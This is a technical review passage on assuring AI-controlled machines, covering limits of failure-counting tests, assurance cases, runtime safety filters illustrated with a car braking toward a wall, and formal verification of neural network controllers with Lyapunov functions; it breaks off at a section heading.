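Counting failures is not enough for the hardest targets, but it doesn't follow that formal proof is the only remedy. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that airliner makers achieve their safety record with code reviews, static analysis (automated inspection of code) and testing, and with very little formal verification. Those methods work because engineers understand conventional programs in detail. They don't understand large neural networks that well, which is why a small filter that they can read and prove correct is attractive. But nobody can confirm by experiment that a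 proved filter fails less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli concede that the decision to use formal verification for such systems must itself rest on extrapolation or reasoning.

### Inputs chosen by an enemy

A failure rate is an average over the inputs in the test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) makes the related point that average accuracy on benchmarks measures capability, not dependable performance over a stated period and under stated conditions. An enemy can search for inputs that make a network fail. If a network misreads one image in a billion, and an enemy finds that image and paints it on the roof of a truck, the network may misread the truck on every pass. Researchers call inputs designed to fool a network adversarial examples, and a change too small for a person to notice is often enough to fool an image classifier.

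The same thing can happen in a control loop without a neural network. In the toy aircraft from the first section, the height error has to stay between −1 and 1. Suppose gusts accelerate the aircraft up or down by 0.8 in the same scaled units. If the gusts change direction at random every tenth of a time unit, the height error is typically about 0.2, and the chance that it exceeds 1 at any given moment is less than one in a million. But an enemy who has gained control of one of the aircraft's surfaces can choose the direction of each push. By reversing the push in time with the aircraft's natural swing, the enemy can drive the error to 1.1 with pushes no stronger than the gusts.

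A tester who flew through random gusts would probably conclude that the design was safe. To prove it safe, an engineer would have to calculate the largest error that any sequence of pushes up to 0.8 can cause. The proof would fail, and the engineer could correct the design.

This argument matters most where an enemy can reach the inputs, as with a drone's radio link or a pump on a poorly protected network. It also depends on the attack falling within the proof's assumptions. A bound for pushes of up to 0.8 gives no guarantee against a push of 2 or a falsified altimeter reading. Testers can also hire people to attack the system. This uncovers faults that an average would hide, but an unsuccessful attack shows only that those attackers found nothing in the time they had. For tasks such as recognising a vehicle, these attacks may still be among the best evidence available, because nobody can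 write down the property to prove.

### Software that changes every month

Test hours count fully only for the version tested. If the fleet in the table receives a new network every month, each version flies only 25,000 hours. Even a month without failures would only support a claim that the failure rate is no more than one in about 8,300 hours. Testers can carry over some confidence from earlier versions only if they assume that the update introduced no new fault.

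A proof about a filter still holds after an update to the controller, because it covers any command the controller could send. Hobbs and colleagues say one reason for the growing use of run-time assurance is the wish to update complex software quickly without repeating a costly verification.

They also warn that a filter is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. An update can leave the proof intact and still make the machine perform worse. The new network might run into the filter's limits every minute, so that the drone stays safe but never completes its task. If the update comes with a heavier camera, the plant has changed and engineers have to redo the proof.

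Another response to rapid change is to produce the whole safety argument faster. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that engineers build and revise it incrementally as the system develops. This would also help with the parts of the system that no filter covers.

### Conditions nobody can rehearse

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones, and Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, call this lack of diversity a key factor. The alarm software in an Ohio control room was one of the programs that failed. Its maker, GE Energy, later said it had run for more than three million hours without showing the fault. By the calculation above, three million clean hours support a claim of one failure in a million hours. But most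 of those hours came from ordinary days, and the operators needed the alarms on the afternoon of the blackout.

Military testers have the same difficulty. On a test range they can fly a few drones against known jammers, but they cannot reproduce an enemy's whole air defence, with damaged equipment and exhausted crews.

A proof needs only a limit on what an event can do to the system, so engineers don't have to reproduce the event in a test. If engineers prove that a drone stays inside its boundary for any position error up to 50 metres, they don't need to know which jammer caused the error. Some limits come from physics and are the same in peace and war. For example, a pressure vessel that bursts at 200 bar does so whatever caused the surge. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a protection system can guard a reactor core using a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity,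 without a detailed model of what is happening inside.

Somebody still has to choose the 50 metres, and people who have never seen the war may choose badly. Nuclear engineers make such choices explicit by fixing design basis events, such as the largest credible tsunami, and designing the plant to withstand them. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that judgements of what is credible are uncertain, and say that designers must also plan for events beyond the design basis. A proof gives no guarantee in those events, so operators depend on spare equipment, manual control and a way to recover. The extra equipment can make a system more expensive and less well suited to the events its designers expected.

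### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for broader evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a proof that software has no critical defects stronger in principle than statistical testing, because it covers all conditions, provided that engineers have dealt with the doubts about its assumptions. They object that a proof covers only what someone has specified. They regard hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall assurance case as the most important, difficult and failure-prone parts of the work. They apply this criticism to "Guaranteed Safe AI", a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using a formal specification, a world model and a verifier. By their count, the proposal addresses three of the eight steps in developing a critical system, and these do not include hazard analysis, requirements validation or the overall assurance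 case.

They would rather base the decision on an assurance case that combines several kinds of evidence and gives sceptics a formal role. Reviewers record each doubt in the case, and the developers must either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For each piece of evidence, the reviewers consider how far it raises their belief in the claim and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. For example, a hundred clean flights in calm weather fit "the drone is safe" and "the drone crashes in strong gusts" about equally well, so they do little to show that the drone is safe. Together, different kinds of evidence can justify more confidence than a proof alone because they have different weaknesses. An error in the model of the aircraft would undermine the proof but not the flight records.

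The weak point of this approach is that people have to judge how much the combined evidence is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. Adding more weak evidence does not help either. They say that random testing and simulated attacks on AI models, the usual methods today, give very low confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby put less weight on proof than the advocates of certified layers do, but they arrive at much the same architecture. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) starts from the requirement that engineers understand the behaviour of critical components almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI, and conclude that designers should minimise their trust in it through defence in depth, with several layers of simpler systems guarding the AI, some of them conventional components backed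 by very strong evidence. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they present this as a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and favour the latter.

Bloomfield and Rushby think a guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, checking that the next turn avoids the hillside is easier than planning a good route through a valley. A simple guard increases both the system's safety and reviewers' confidence in it. A second, differently designed AI that compares its answers with those of the first probably also increases safety, but it raises reviewers' confidence less because they cannot assume that the two fail independently. A guard that has to recognise pedestrians may itself need AI, in which case Bloomfield and Rushby want the guard to be different from the main system and demonstrably more reliable.

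### Dividing the work between proof and test

Proof is better than testing for claims that must hold in every case and that engineers can write as equations, such as the claim that no command can take a drone out of its safe set. But such a proof relies on facts that must come from tests, including the aircraft's mass and drag, actuator delay and sensor errors. In these tests, the testers try to break an assumption instead of counting failures. For example, measuring how slowly a control surface responds in extreme cold may take an afternoon, and it can reveal more than a thousand hours of routine flying would.

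Tests also have to show that the machine is useful, because *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats achieving the intended outcomes as part of assurance. A drone whose filter never lets it take off would not meet this requirement.

Proof and testing can also reinforce each other. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that n hours without failure give, on their own, only about even odds of another n. The odds improve greatly if reviewers already have reason to believe that the component contains no faults, and a proof can provide that reason. If they are 90% sure of this before testing, and the component then runs for n hours without failure, the chance of another n failure-free hours is at least 97%, whatever the failure rate of a faulty component would be. Over any longer period, the chance never falls below 90%. Operators can start with a small fleet and use each failure-free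 period to justify expanding it.

The 90% is how sure the reviewers are of the model, the specification and the tools that checked the proof. If they are only 50% sure, the chance of another n hours without a failure may be as low as 83%. A developer who wants credit for a proof therefore has good reason to spend much of the test budget checking the proof's assumptions.

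## How does a safety filter keep an AI controller within safe limits?

To build a safety filter, engineers describe the permitted states, find a smaller safe set among them, design a backup controller that can keep the machine in that set, and choose a rule for overriding the AI. Hobbs and colleagues work through these steps for a car driving straight at a wall, an example simple enough to solve by hand.

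Suppose the car can speed up or slow down at no more than 1 m/s². Real brakes are several times stronger, but this limit keeps the arithmetic simple. The car's state is x₁, minus its distance from the wall in metres, and x₂, its speed towards the wall. The command u is the acceleration, so x₁ changes at the rate x₂ and x₂ changes at the rate u. A neural network chooses u, and the filter can change u before it reaches the motor and brakes.

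### The safe set and the backup controller

The car is in a permitted state until it hits the wall, so the constraint set is x₁ ≤ 0, whatever the speed. But a car that brakes at 1 m/s² from a speed v needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the highest safe speed at 50 m from the wall is 10 m/s. At 12 m/s the car needs 72 m, and it would hit the wall at about 6.6 m/s even under full braking.

The safe set contains the states from which the car can still stop in time. While the car is approaching the wall, these are the states in which

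h = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

h is twice the car's distance from the wall minus the square of its speed. Half of h is the gap that full braking would leave between the car and the wall. At 50 m and 9.5 m/s, h is 9.75, so the gap would be about 4.9 m. A car that is standing still or moving away from the wall is safe at any distance.

Full braking serves as the backup controller. To see why it works, differentiate h along the motion:

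dh/dt = −2x₂(1 + u).

Under full braking (u = −1), h stays constant, so a car that starts braking fully inside the safe set stays inside it until it stops. Under any weaker braking, h falls. Every filter for this car must therefore apply full braking by the time h reaches zero. The main types of filter differ in what they do before then.

### Simplex: switching to the backup

A Simplex filter is a switch between the AI and the backup controller. In each control cycle, it predicts where the AI's command would take the car by the next cycle. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the filter passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

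Suppose the filter runs ten times a second, the car is 50 m from the wall and moving towards it at 9.5 m/s, and the AI keeps commanding full acceleration. One cycle of acceleration would reduce h from 9.75 to 5.9, and a second would reduce it to 2.1, so the filter allows both. A third would reduce h to −1.8, so the filter brakes fully instead, and the command jumps from +1 to −1 within one cycle.

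While the car brakes, h stays at 2.1, but a burst of acceleration reduces h by less when the car is moving slowly. So after 4.6 seconds of braking, at 5.1 m/s, the filter lets the AI accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brakes again. Engineers call this repeated switching "chatter", and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant. One remedy is a latched filter, which leaves the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the car stopping or a human operator returning control to the AI.

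The car in this example stops half a centimetre from the wall. Engineers would normally add a buffer by placing the limit some distance in front of the wall.

### Control barrier functions: limiting how fast h may fall

A control barrier function filter starts to act earlier and more gently. It requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero. It follows that h is never less than its starting value times e^(−αt), so it cannot become negative.

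Substituting the car's dh/dt gives a limit on the command:

u ≤ −1 + αh/(2x₂).

With α = 1 per second at 50 m and 9.5 m/s, the last term is 9.75/19, or about 0.51, so the filter allows an acceleration of at most about −0.49 m/s². The car must therefore brake at about half strength, while the Simplex filter still allows full acceleration in the same state.

The filter sends the command closest to the AI's that satisfies the limit. If the AI commands −0.6, the filter passes it unchanged, and if the AI commands anything above −0.49, the filter sends −0.49. For a machine with several actuators and limits, the filter must solve a quadratic program, a standard optimisation that minimises the squared difference from the AI's command subject to linear inequalities. This works when the equations of motion are linear in the command, even if they are not linear in the state.

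The constant α determines how early the filter acts. At 9.5 m/s, a filter with α = 1 starts to reduce a full-acceleration command 64 m from the wall. A filter with α = 5 starts at 49 m and then has to increase the braking more quickly. If the filter runs in discrete steps, α also has an upper bound. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024), proves one version safe provided that α is smaller than one divided by the length of the control cycle. For a filter that runs ten times a second, α must be below 10 per second.

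The hard part is finding a suitable h. The distance from the wall is positive in every permitted state, but it changes at a rate that depends on the current speed and not on the current command, so the condition puts no limit on u. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) describes the usual remedy, a high-order control barrier function, which applies the condition more than once. For the car, the first application requires the speed to be at most α times the distance, and the second limits the acceleration so that this stays true. But α must be small enough for the weak brakes to meet the requirement. If both applications use the same α and the filter has to work from 50 m inwards, α can be at most about 0.14, which limits the car to 7.1 m/s at 50 m, where the better function allowed 10 m/s.

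### Blended filters: mixing the two commands

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a filter that needs no optimisation. It computes a weighted average of the AI's command and the backup's:

u = (1 − λ) · u(AI) + λ · u(backup), with λ = exp(−β · max(0, h)).

Far inside the safe set, h is large and λ is close to zero, so the AI has almost full control. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how close to the boundary the transition happens.

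With β = 0.1, λ is 0.38 at 50 m and 9.5 m/s. If the AI commands full acceleration, the filter sends 0.62 × 1 − 0.38 × 1, or about +0.25, so the car still speeds up, but slowly. At 47 m, with the same speed and AI command, λ is 0.69 and the weighted average is a braking command of −0.37. The safety proof depends on λ varying without jumps, so that the backup has almost full control by the time the car nears the boundary.

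The table compares the three filters on the car, using the same values of α and β. All figures are accelerations in m/s².

| Distance and speed | AI's command | Simplex | Barrier function | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m, 9.5 m/s | +1 | +1 | −0.49 | +0.25 |
| 50 m, 9.5 m/s | 0 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.38 |
| 50 m, 9.5 m/s | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.75 |
| 47 m, 9.5 m/s | +1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.37 |

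In the third row, the AI is already braking hard enough to satisfy the barrier condition. The blended filter still changes the AI's command, because λ depends only on the state and not on the command.

### Checking safety by simulating the backup manoeuvre

Most machines have a safe set too complex to write in one line of algebra. One general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats safety as a game between the controller and a worst-case disturbance. A computer works backwards from the failure states to find every state from which the controller can avoid failure despite that disturbance. This gives the largest possible safe set, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. With 100 values for each variable, the car, which has two variables, needs 10,000 grid points, and a machine with six needs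 a trillion.

The alternative is to test one state at a time during operation. The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state and checks two things:

- The machine stays in permitted states throughout the manoeuvre.
- The manoeuvre ends in a backup set, a small set of states in which the machine can remain safely for ever.

For the car, the backup set contains the states in which it is standing still in front of the wall. Starting 50 m from the wall at 9.5 m/s, the simulated car stops after 9.5 seconds with 4.9 m to spare, so the starting state is safe. Starting from the same distance at 12 m/s, it hits the wall after 5.4 seconds. The filter classifies both states correctly without a formula for h. A Simplex filter of this kind predicts the state that the AI's command would produce, runs the simulation from there, and passes the command only if the simulation succeeds.

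Other machines need different backup sets. Hobbs and colleagues mention loiter circles for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, and orbits that keep a spacecraft clear of its neighbour without using fuel. Singletary and colleagues, who tested their filter on a modified F-16 with a human pilot, used a level 180-degree turn as the backup manoeuvre. The radius of such a turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km, so the filter has to start the turn well before the aircraft reaches a boundary.

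The simulation has to be long enough for the manoeuvre to finish. If the car's filter looked only five seconds ahead, it could not confirm that a car doing more than 5 m/s would stop, so it would hold the car to 5 m/s even a kilometre from the wall. A longer simulation removes this restriction but takes more computing time and gives model errors longer to build up. A larger backup set shortens the manoeuvre but requires more mathematical work in advance. The filter could also miss a brief violation between the instants that the computer checks. If those instants are a tenth of a second apart, a car at 9.5 m/s covers almost a metre between checks. Engineers can check more instants or add a margin that covers the gaps.

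Barrier functions are harder to use with a simulated safe set. The filter needs the derivative of h, so it must calculate how a small change in the present state would alter every later point of the manoeuvre. This requires a matrix whose number of entries is the square of the number of state variables. The F-16 model has eight variables, so the computer would have to track 64 extra quantities along the path. The blended filter needs only the value of h, which Singletary and colleagues define as the smallest margin along the simulated path, including the margin at its end. It can therefore handle larger models. It can also combine several limits, such as an altitude floor and a geofence, by taking the smallest of their margins.

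### The invariance theorem and its assumptions

A set is invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Nagumo's theorem applies to a set defined by h ≥ 0, where h is a function of the system's state. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the set is invariant exactly when dh/dt is at least zero everywhere on its boundary. Only full braking meets this condition on the boundary of the car's safe set.

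Hsu and colleagues prove a more general theorem that covers filters which switch, optimise or simulate. Their filter has a monitor, which approves a command only if the backup could still keep the machine safe after the next step, whatever the disturbance. The filter must send an approved command whenever the backup's own command would be approved. If the monitor approves the backup's command at the start, the machine stays safe from then on, because each approved command leads to a state where the backup still works, so that state has an approved command too. This holds even if the filter never uses the backup.

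The theorem holds only under certain assumptions, and the car shows what each is worth:

- **A safe start.** If engineers switch the filter on at 50 m and 12 m/s, no command can prevent the crash. Full braking only reduces the speed of impact.
- **A correct model.** If wet ground reduces the braking to 0.8 m/s², a car doing 9.5 m/s needs 56 m to stop. The filter would still treat 50 m as safe.
- **A known state.** Suppose the sensors read 50 m and 9.5 m/s, but the true values are 48 m and 10 m/s. The car then needs 50 m to stop and has only 48.
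- **A bounded disturbance.** If a slope can add up to 0.2 m/s² towards the wall, engineers can include it and lower the greatest safe speed at 50 m to 8.9 m/s. The proof says nothing about a steeper slope.
- **Fast enough computation.** The filter must finish its calculation within each control cycle. At 9.5 m/s, every tenth of a second by which the brakes act late costs almost a metre, and older equipment can add delays of its own.

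Engineers can relax some of these assumptions by proving safety for a range of conditions. With a barrier function, they require the condition on dh/dt to hold for every disturbance in the range. They often need to check only the extreme values, which for the car are the steepest slopes in each direction. With a simulated manoeuvre, the filter computes everywhere the machine might end up. If a slope could change the car's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² either way, the car would need between 38 and 56 m to stop from 9.5 m/s. The filter would reject the state because the car might need more than 50 m. A wider range makes the guarantee apply to more conditions but restricts the AI more.

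If a disturbance has no firm upper limit, engineers can instead prove that the machine stays safe with a stated probability. Such a guarantee allows occasional failures even when every assumption is correct. Hsu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but warn that a statistical assessment can miss rare and extreme events in high-stakes uses such as autonomous driving.

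### Why the guarantee does not depend on the AI

The car's calculations don't depend on how the neural network chooses its commands, so the theorem by Hsu and colleagues holds for every possible primary controller, including one that commands full acceleration all the way to the wall. As long as the assumptions hold, the filtered car will stop in time even if the network is badly trained or an enemy has tampered with it.

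The Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders run their own programs on a swarm of small robots over the internet, puts this into practice. Its operators could not realistically verify every program visitors submit. According to Hobbs and colleagues, they treat each program as a black box and use control barrier functions to keep the robots from colliding.

This independence requires that the AI affect the machine only through the filter. If the network could also send commands directly to the brakes or change the filter's settings, the proof would not apply. Nor does it apply if the filter relies on the network's estimate of distance from a camera image. If the network estimates 60 m when the wall is 50 m away, the filter will allow speeds of up to 11 m/s, which is too fast. To keep the guarantee independent of the AI, the filter needs its own sensors or a proven bound on the network's error.

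In some designs, neither the AI nor the backup controller needs its own proof. The filter simulates each manoeuvre before relying on it, so an unverified program, even a neural network, can suggest the manoeuvres. If a new manoeuvre fails this check, the machine follows the most recent one that passed until it reaches the backup set. The proof then depends on the simulation and the backup set.

### Choosing between the filters

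Hobbs and colleagues simulated the car with four filters that ran ten times a second. Two were Simplex filters and two were barrier-function filters, and one of each type used a formula for the safe set while the other used a simulated manoeuvre. The car started at rest a short way from the wall, and the primary controller always commanded full acceleration. All four filters kept the car within similar regions, although the barrier-function filters were slightly more cautious because of α. For a machine this simple, the choice of filter affects how the ride feels much more than where the car can go.

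Of the three filters, Simplex changes the command most abruptly. Barrier-function and blended filters change it smoothly, but the resulting motion can still be uneven. When the F-16's pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Singletary and colleagues say that giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce this motion, but they chose to preserve the pilot's authority.

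A Simplex filter with a formula for h needs the least computing, because it makes one prediction and checks one inequality per cycle. A Simplex filter that uses a simulated manoeuvre must run the whole simulation every cycle. A barrier-function filter must calculate derivatives and solve an optimisation problem, and its simulated form also needs the large matrix of sensitivities. The blended filter needs the simulation but neither the matrix nor the optimisation. Hobbs and colleagues note that size, weight and power limit the computers on board some machines, so designers may prefer a simple filter to an optimal one.

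The filters also differ in the preparation they need. Ravaioli and colleagues explain that, of the four types in their software, only a barrier-function filter with a formula for h does not require a backup controller. Engineers should still provide one in case the optimisation finds no solution. The software, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its contractors, calculates the derivatives automatically, which removes a common source of human error, but engineers still have to supply the limits and the model of the machine.

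It is harder to say which filter restricts performance least. Simplex leaves the AI's commands alone for longest, but then takes control away completely. A barrier-function filter intervenes earlier and changes each command as little as its condition allows. A blended filter alters even safe commands near the boundary, and on the F-16 it began to act relatively far from the altitude floor. Hsu and colleagues show that, in theory, an AI designed to work with a perfect filter can perform as well as the best possible safe controller. Nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots, so in practice engineers lose some performance. They can recover part of it by training the AI to anticipate the filter. In the car, such an AI would learn to slow down before the wall instead of triggering the brakes.

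### Learned filters

Finding h or a good backup manoeuvre is difficult for a complicated machine, so researchers also use neural networks to do it. A network can learn an approximation of h from simulated crashes and near-crashes, even for machines with far too many variables for a grid. But if the learned h is 1 in a state where the true value is −1, the filter would allow a command that leads to a crash. Hsu and colleagues stress that filters with such learned monitors come with no guarantee, however useful they are in practice.

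Researchers can restore a guarantee in several ways. They can verify the learned function after training, for example by using limits on how fast it can change between tested points. They can give a statistical guarantee if the conditions in service come from the same distribution as those in training. Or they can use the network only to propose a backup manoeuvre, and check whether it is safe using a simulation with bounded errors. With this last approach, a poor network makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe.

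*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) uses learned components in both the controller and the filter of a robot arm. One network adds corrections to a conventional controller, a second estimates effects such as friction that the equations leave out, and a third learns a Lyapunov function V. The formula for V keeps it positive everywhere except at the resting point, whatever the third network has learned. The filter requires V to shrink at a minimum rate, dV/dt ≤ −αV, which makes it a filter for stability as well as safety. Because there is only one inequality, the filter can calculate the acceptable command closest to the controller's without running an optimisation.

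On a two-joint arm, tracking error fell by 41% with ordinary friction and by 24% with severe friction, and most of the improvement came from the learned Lyapunov function, V. These figures measure accuracy, not stability. One condition of the stability proof is that V must shrink fast enough by itself in states where the motors have no immediate effect on it. Cirrincione and Fagiolini show that these states form a surface, not just an isolated point. They propose to check the condition empirically, so this part of the guarantee depends on testing.

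Their theorem that the filter can always find an acceptable command also assumes unlimited torque. Near the surface where the motors lose their effect on V, the formula can require a larger correction than a real motor can supply. The car has the same problem, because a filter that assumed unlimited braking would approve 12 m/s at 50 m. Finally, V must shrink with enough margin to allow for error in the learned friction model, so engineers need a reliable bound on that error before they can rely on the proof.

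## Can a neural network controller itself be proved stable?

Engineers can prove a neural network controller stable if the system is small and they know its equations. They can also do so for some much larger systems, such as power grids, where most of the proof follows from the physics. These methods prove that the plant settles at its resting point with the network in full control, whereas a filter corrects the commands of an unproved network. Engineers can either train a network and then have a computer check a proof of its stability, or restrict the network's structure so that every version of it is stable. All the results below come from simulation or numerical calculation, not from laboratory hardware or the field.

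### The Lyapunov conditions

Both approaches rely on a Lyapunov function V that meets the three conditions from the first section: it is zero at the resting point, is positive everywhere else and falls along every path. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, engineers often write the third condition as V(next state) − V(present state) ≤ −κ · V(present state), where κ is a small positive constant. If κ is 0.1, V falls by at least a tenth at every step, and after 44 steps less than 1% of its starting value is left.

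The path must also stay where the conditions hold. Engineers therefore look for a number ρ such that any state with V below ρ leads to another state inside the region they have checked. These states form a certified part of the region of attraction. The true region is usually larger.

When V is a neural network, engineers can satisfy the first two conditions by design. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* takes the absolute difference between the network's output and its output at the resting point, then adds a term that grows with distance from that point. The sum is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, whatever the network has learned. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a network that keeps V between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from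 the resting point. Only the third condition then needs checking, but it is the hardest to check because it involves the controller, the plant and V together.

### Training on counterexamples

In the usual training method, a computer searches for states in which V fails to fall, adds these counterexamples to the training data, adjusts the controller and V until these failures disappear, and then searches again.

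Earlier methods ran a slow, exact solver in every round of training to find states that violate the stability condition. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* replaced the solver with a faster search that starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. The exact verifier runs only after training.

The loop needs a reasonable starting point. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that training both networks from random settings often fails. They first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then train V to suit that controller, and then train the two together. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, begin instead with a function that approaches 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. This lets them choose training states on both sides of the edge, and they widen the training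 region as simulated paths reach further out. They train on counterexamples in the second stage.

Their experiments also show that a network can behave well in simulation without being proved stable. When Li and colleagues left out the counterexample stage for a cart balancing a pole, all the simulated paths they sampled still reached the resting point, but V did not pass the formal check in any of the training runs. The network may have been stable, but this V could not be used to prove it.

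### How a verifier checks every state

A region contains infinitely many states, so a verifier cannot check them one by one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used program, α,β-CROWN, checks a box of states at once. The program calculates a lower limit on how much V falls anywhere in the box, a step called bound propagation. If that limit is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, the program splits the box into smaller ones and tries again, which is called branch-and-bound.

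A system with one state variable x is enough to show the method. Suppose that for x between 0 and 1, away from the resting point, V falls in one step by

F(x) = 0.6 − x + 2 · max(0, x − 0.5).

The last term is a single neuron, which is off below 0.5 and on above it. The smallest value of F is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so V falls everywhere. To prove this without checking every x, the verifier replaces the neuron with a straight line that never lies above it. The simplest such line is zero, which gives F ≥ 0.6 − x. This bound is −0.4 at x = 1, so the first attempt is inconclusive.

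The verifier then splits the interval at 0.5. In the left half the neuron is off and F is 0.6 − x, which is at least 0.1. In the right half the neuron is on and F is x − 0.4, which is also at least 0.1. F is therefore at least 0.1 on the whole interval, which completes the proof.

The program can also tilt the line to 0.5(x − 0.5), which never lies above the neuron's output either and gives F ≥ 0.1 over the whole interval without cutting it. For a real network, the verifier passes such lines through every layer and through the equations of the plant. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

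The main obstacle is the number of boxes, which can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, like the grid in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. A verifier splits boxes only where necessary, which postpones this growth but doesn't prevent it.

The way the condition is formulated also affects how large a region can be certified. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a chosen box, then certified the largest set of the form V < ρ that fitted inside. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* gives an example in which a two-variable state shrinks by 10% at each step. The box is a square with sides of length 2, and V is the squared distance from the centre. Every path that starts in the square stays there and converges to the centre, but the earlier methods certify only the circle inside, which has 79% of the area. The newer condition requires each state in the box either to have V of at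 least ρ, or to lead to a sufficiently lower V and a next state still in the box. This certifies the whole square. The newer condition also made it possible to certify a controller for a simulated quadrotor, where the search always found counterexamples under the old requirement.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead assign a yes-or-no variable to each neuron that might be on or off, and a mixed-integer solver searches for the worst case. This encodes the neurons exactly, but they still have to approximate the plant's equations with straight-line bounds. dReal, an older general-purpose solver, divides the region using interval arithmetic. On six problems with two state variables, Li and colleagues' extended version of α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds each, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours.

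A proof also depends on the program checking the whole region it is supposed to. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* reports a mistake in an earlier research program for a six-state aircraft model. The program should have skipped only a small box around the resting point, but it skipped every state in which at least one variable was close to zero, about 47% of the region. After the programmers corrected the mistake, the program could no longer complete the training. Rounding errors inside a verifier can also undermine a proof.

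### Which systems researchers have certified

The table lists the main results. A flat quadrotor is a simplified drone that moves only up, down and sideways in a vertical plane.

| System | State variables | Proved property | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state measured | 2 | Stability | 33 seconds | *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4, including 2 estimation errors | Stability | 94 seconds | *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* |
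| Flat quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | Stability | 1.1 hours | *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* |
| Flat quadrotor with lidar | 8, including 4 estimation errors | Stability | 8.9 hours | *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Convergence to a small set around rest | 21 hours | Li and colleagues (2025) |
| Flat quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | State never leaves a given set | 58 hours | Li and colleagues (2025) |
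| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | None; simulated paths only | – | Li and colleagues (2025) |

The lidar result was new in 2024 because the controller received six distance readings instead of the true state. A second neural network estimated the state from those readings, so the proof also had to cover errors in the estimate, which doubled the number of variables from four to eight.

The certified region was small. It was part of a box that the verifier searched, which extended 10 centimetres above and below the target height and 36 degrees either side of level, with an initial height estimate wrong by no more than 5 centimetres. In simulation the controller also recovered from many states that the proof does not cover. The networks were also small. The quadrotor's controller had two layers of eight neurons.

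The 2025 results covered much larger regions. For the cart and pole, Li and colleagues certified a region about 330 times the volume of the best earlier one. They also treated time as continuous, so the verifier had to bound the product of V's slope and the plant's rate of change. Straight lines approximate such products poorly, which helps explain why the cart and pole, with four variables, took longer to verify than the 2024 quadrotor with eight.

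Their region for the planar quadrotor was on average 150,000 times larger than the previous best, but they confirmed it only by searching for counterexamples. They formally proved a weaker property, that a state inside one particular set never leaves it. For the quadrotor with 12 variables, more than a million simulated paths all converged, but a longer search often found states where the Lyapunov function V did not decrease.

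### The gap around the resting point

Even a successful proof often excludes a small region around the equilibrium. The Lyapunov function V is almost zero there and barely decreases, so even slightly loose bounds in the verifier make the result inconclusive. Engineers can handle this region in several ways, some of which give weaker guarantees than others.

According to Li and colleagues, the 2024 method excluded a small rectangle. They instead exclude a set V ≤ c, and prove that every path from the certified region enters this set and stays there. A drone, for example, would end up hovering very close to the target but might never settle exactly on it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a small neighbourhood, and say that their check therefore does not establish asymptotic stability.

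*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* fills the gap with a second proof. Close to the resting point, a linear model describes almost any smooth system well, and a simple quadratic Lyapunov function can prove that model stable. The proof carries over to the real system if the curvature of its equations is small enough. But the paper estimates the maximum curvature from a dense set of sample points, and a higher value could lie between them. The proof would fail if the true maximum were more than about 1.5 times the estimate in the magnetic levitation example, or about eight times in the other example. A complete proof would require a guaranteed upper bound on the curvature instead of an estimate from samples.

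### Dependence on the model

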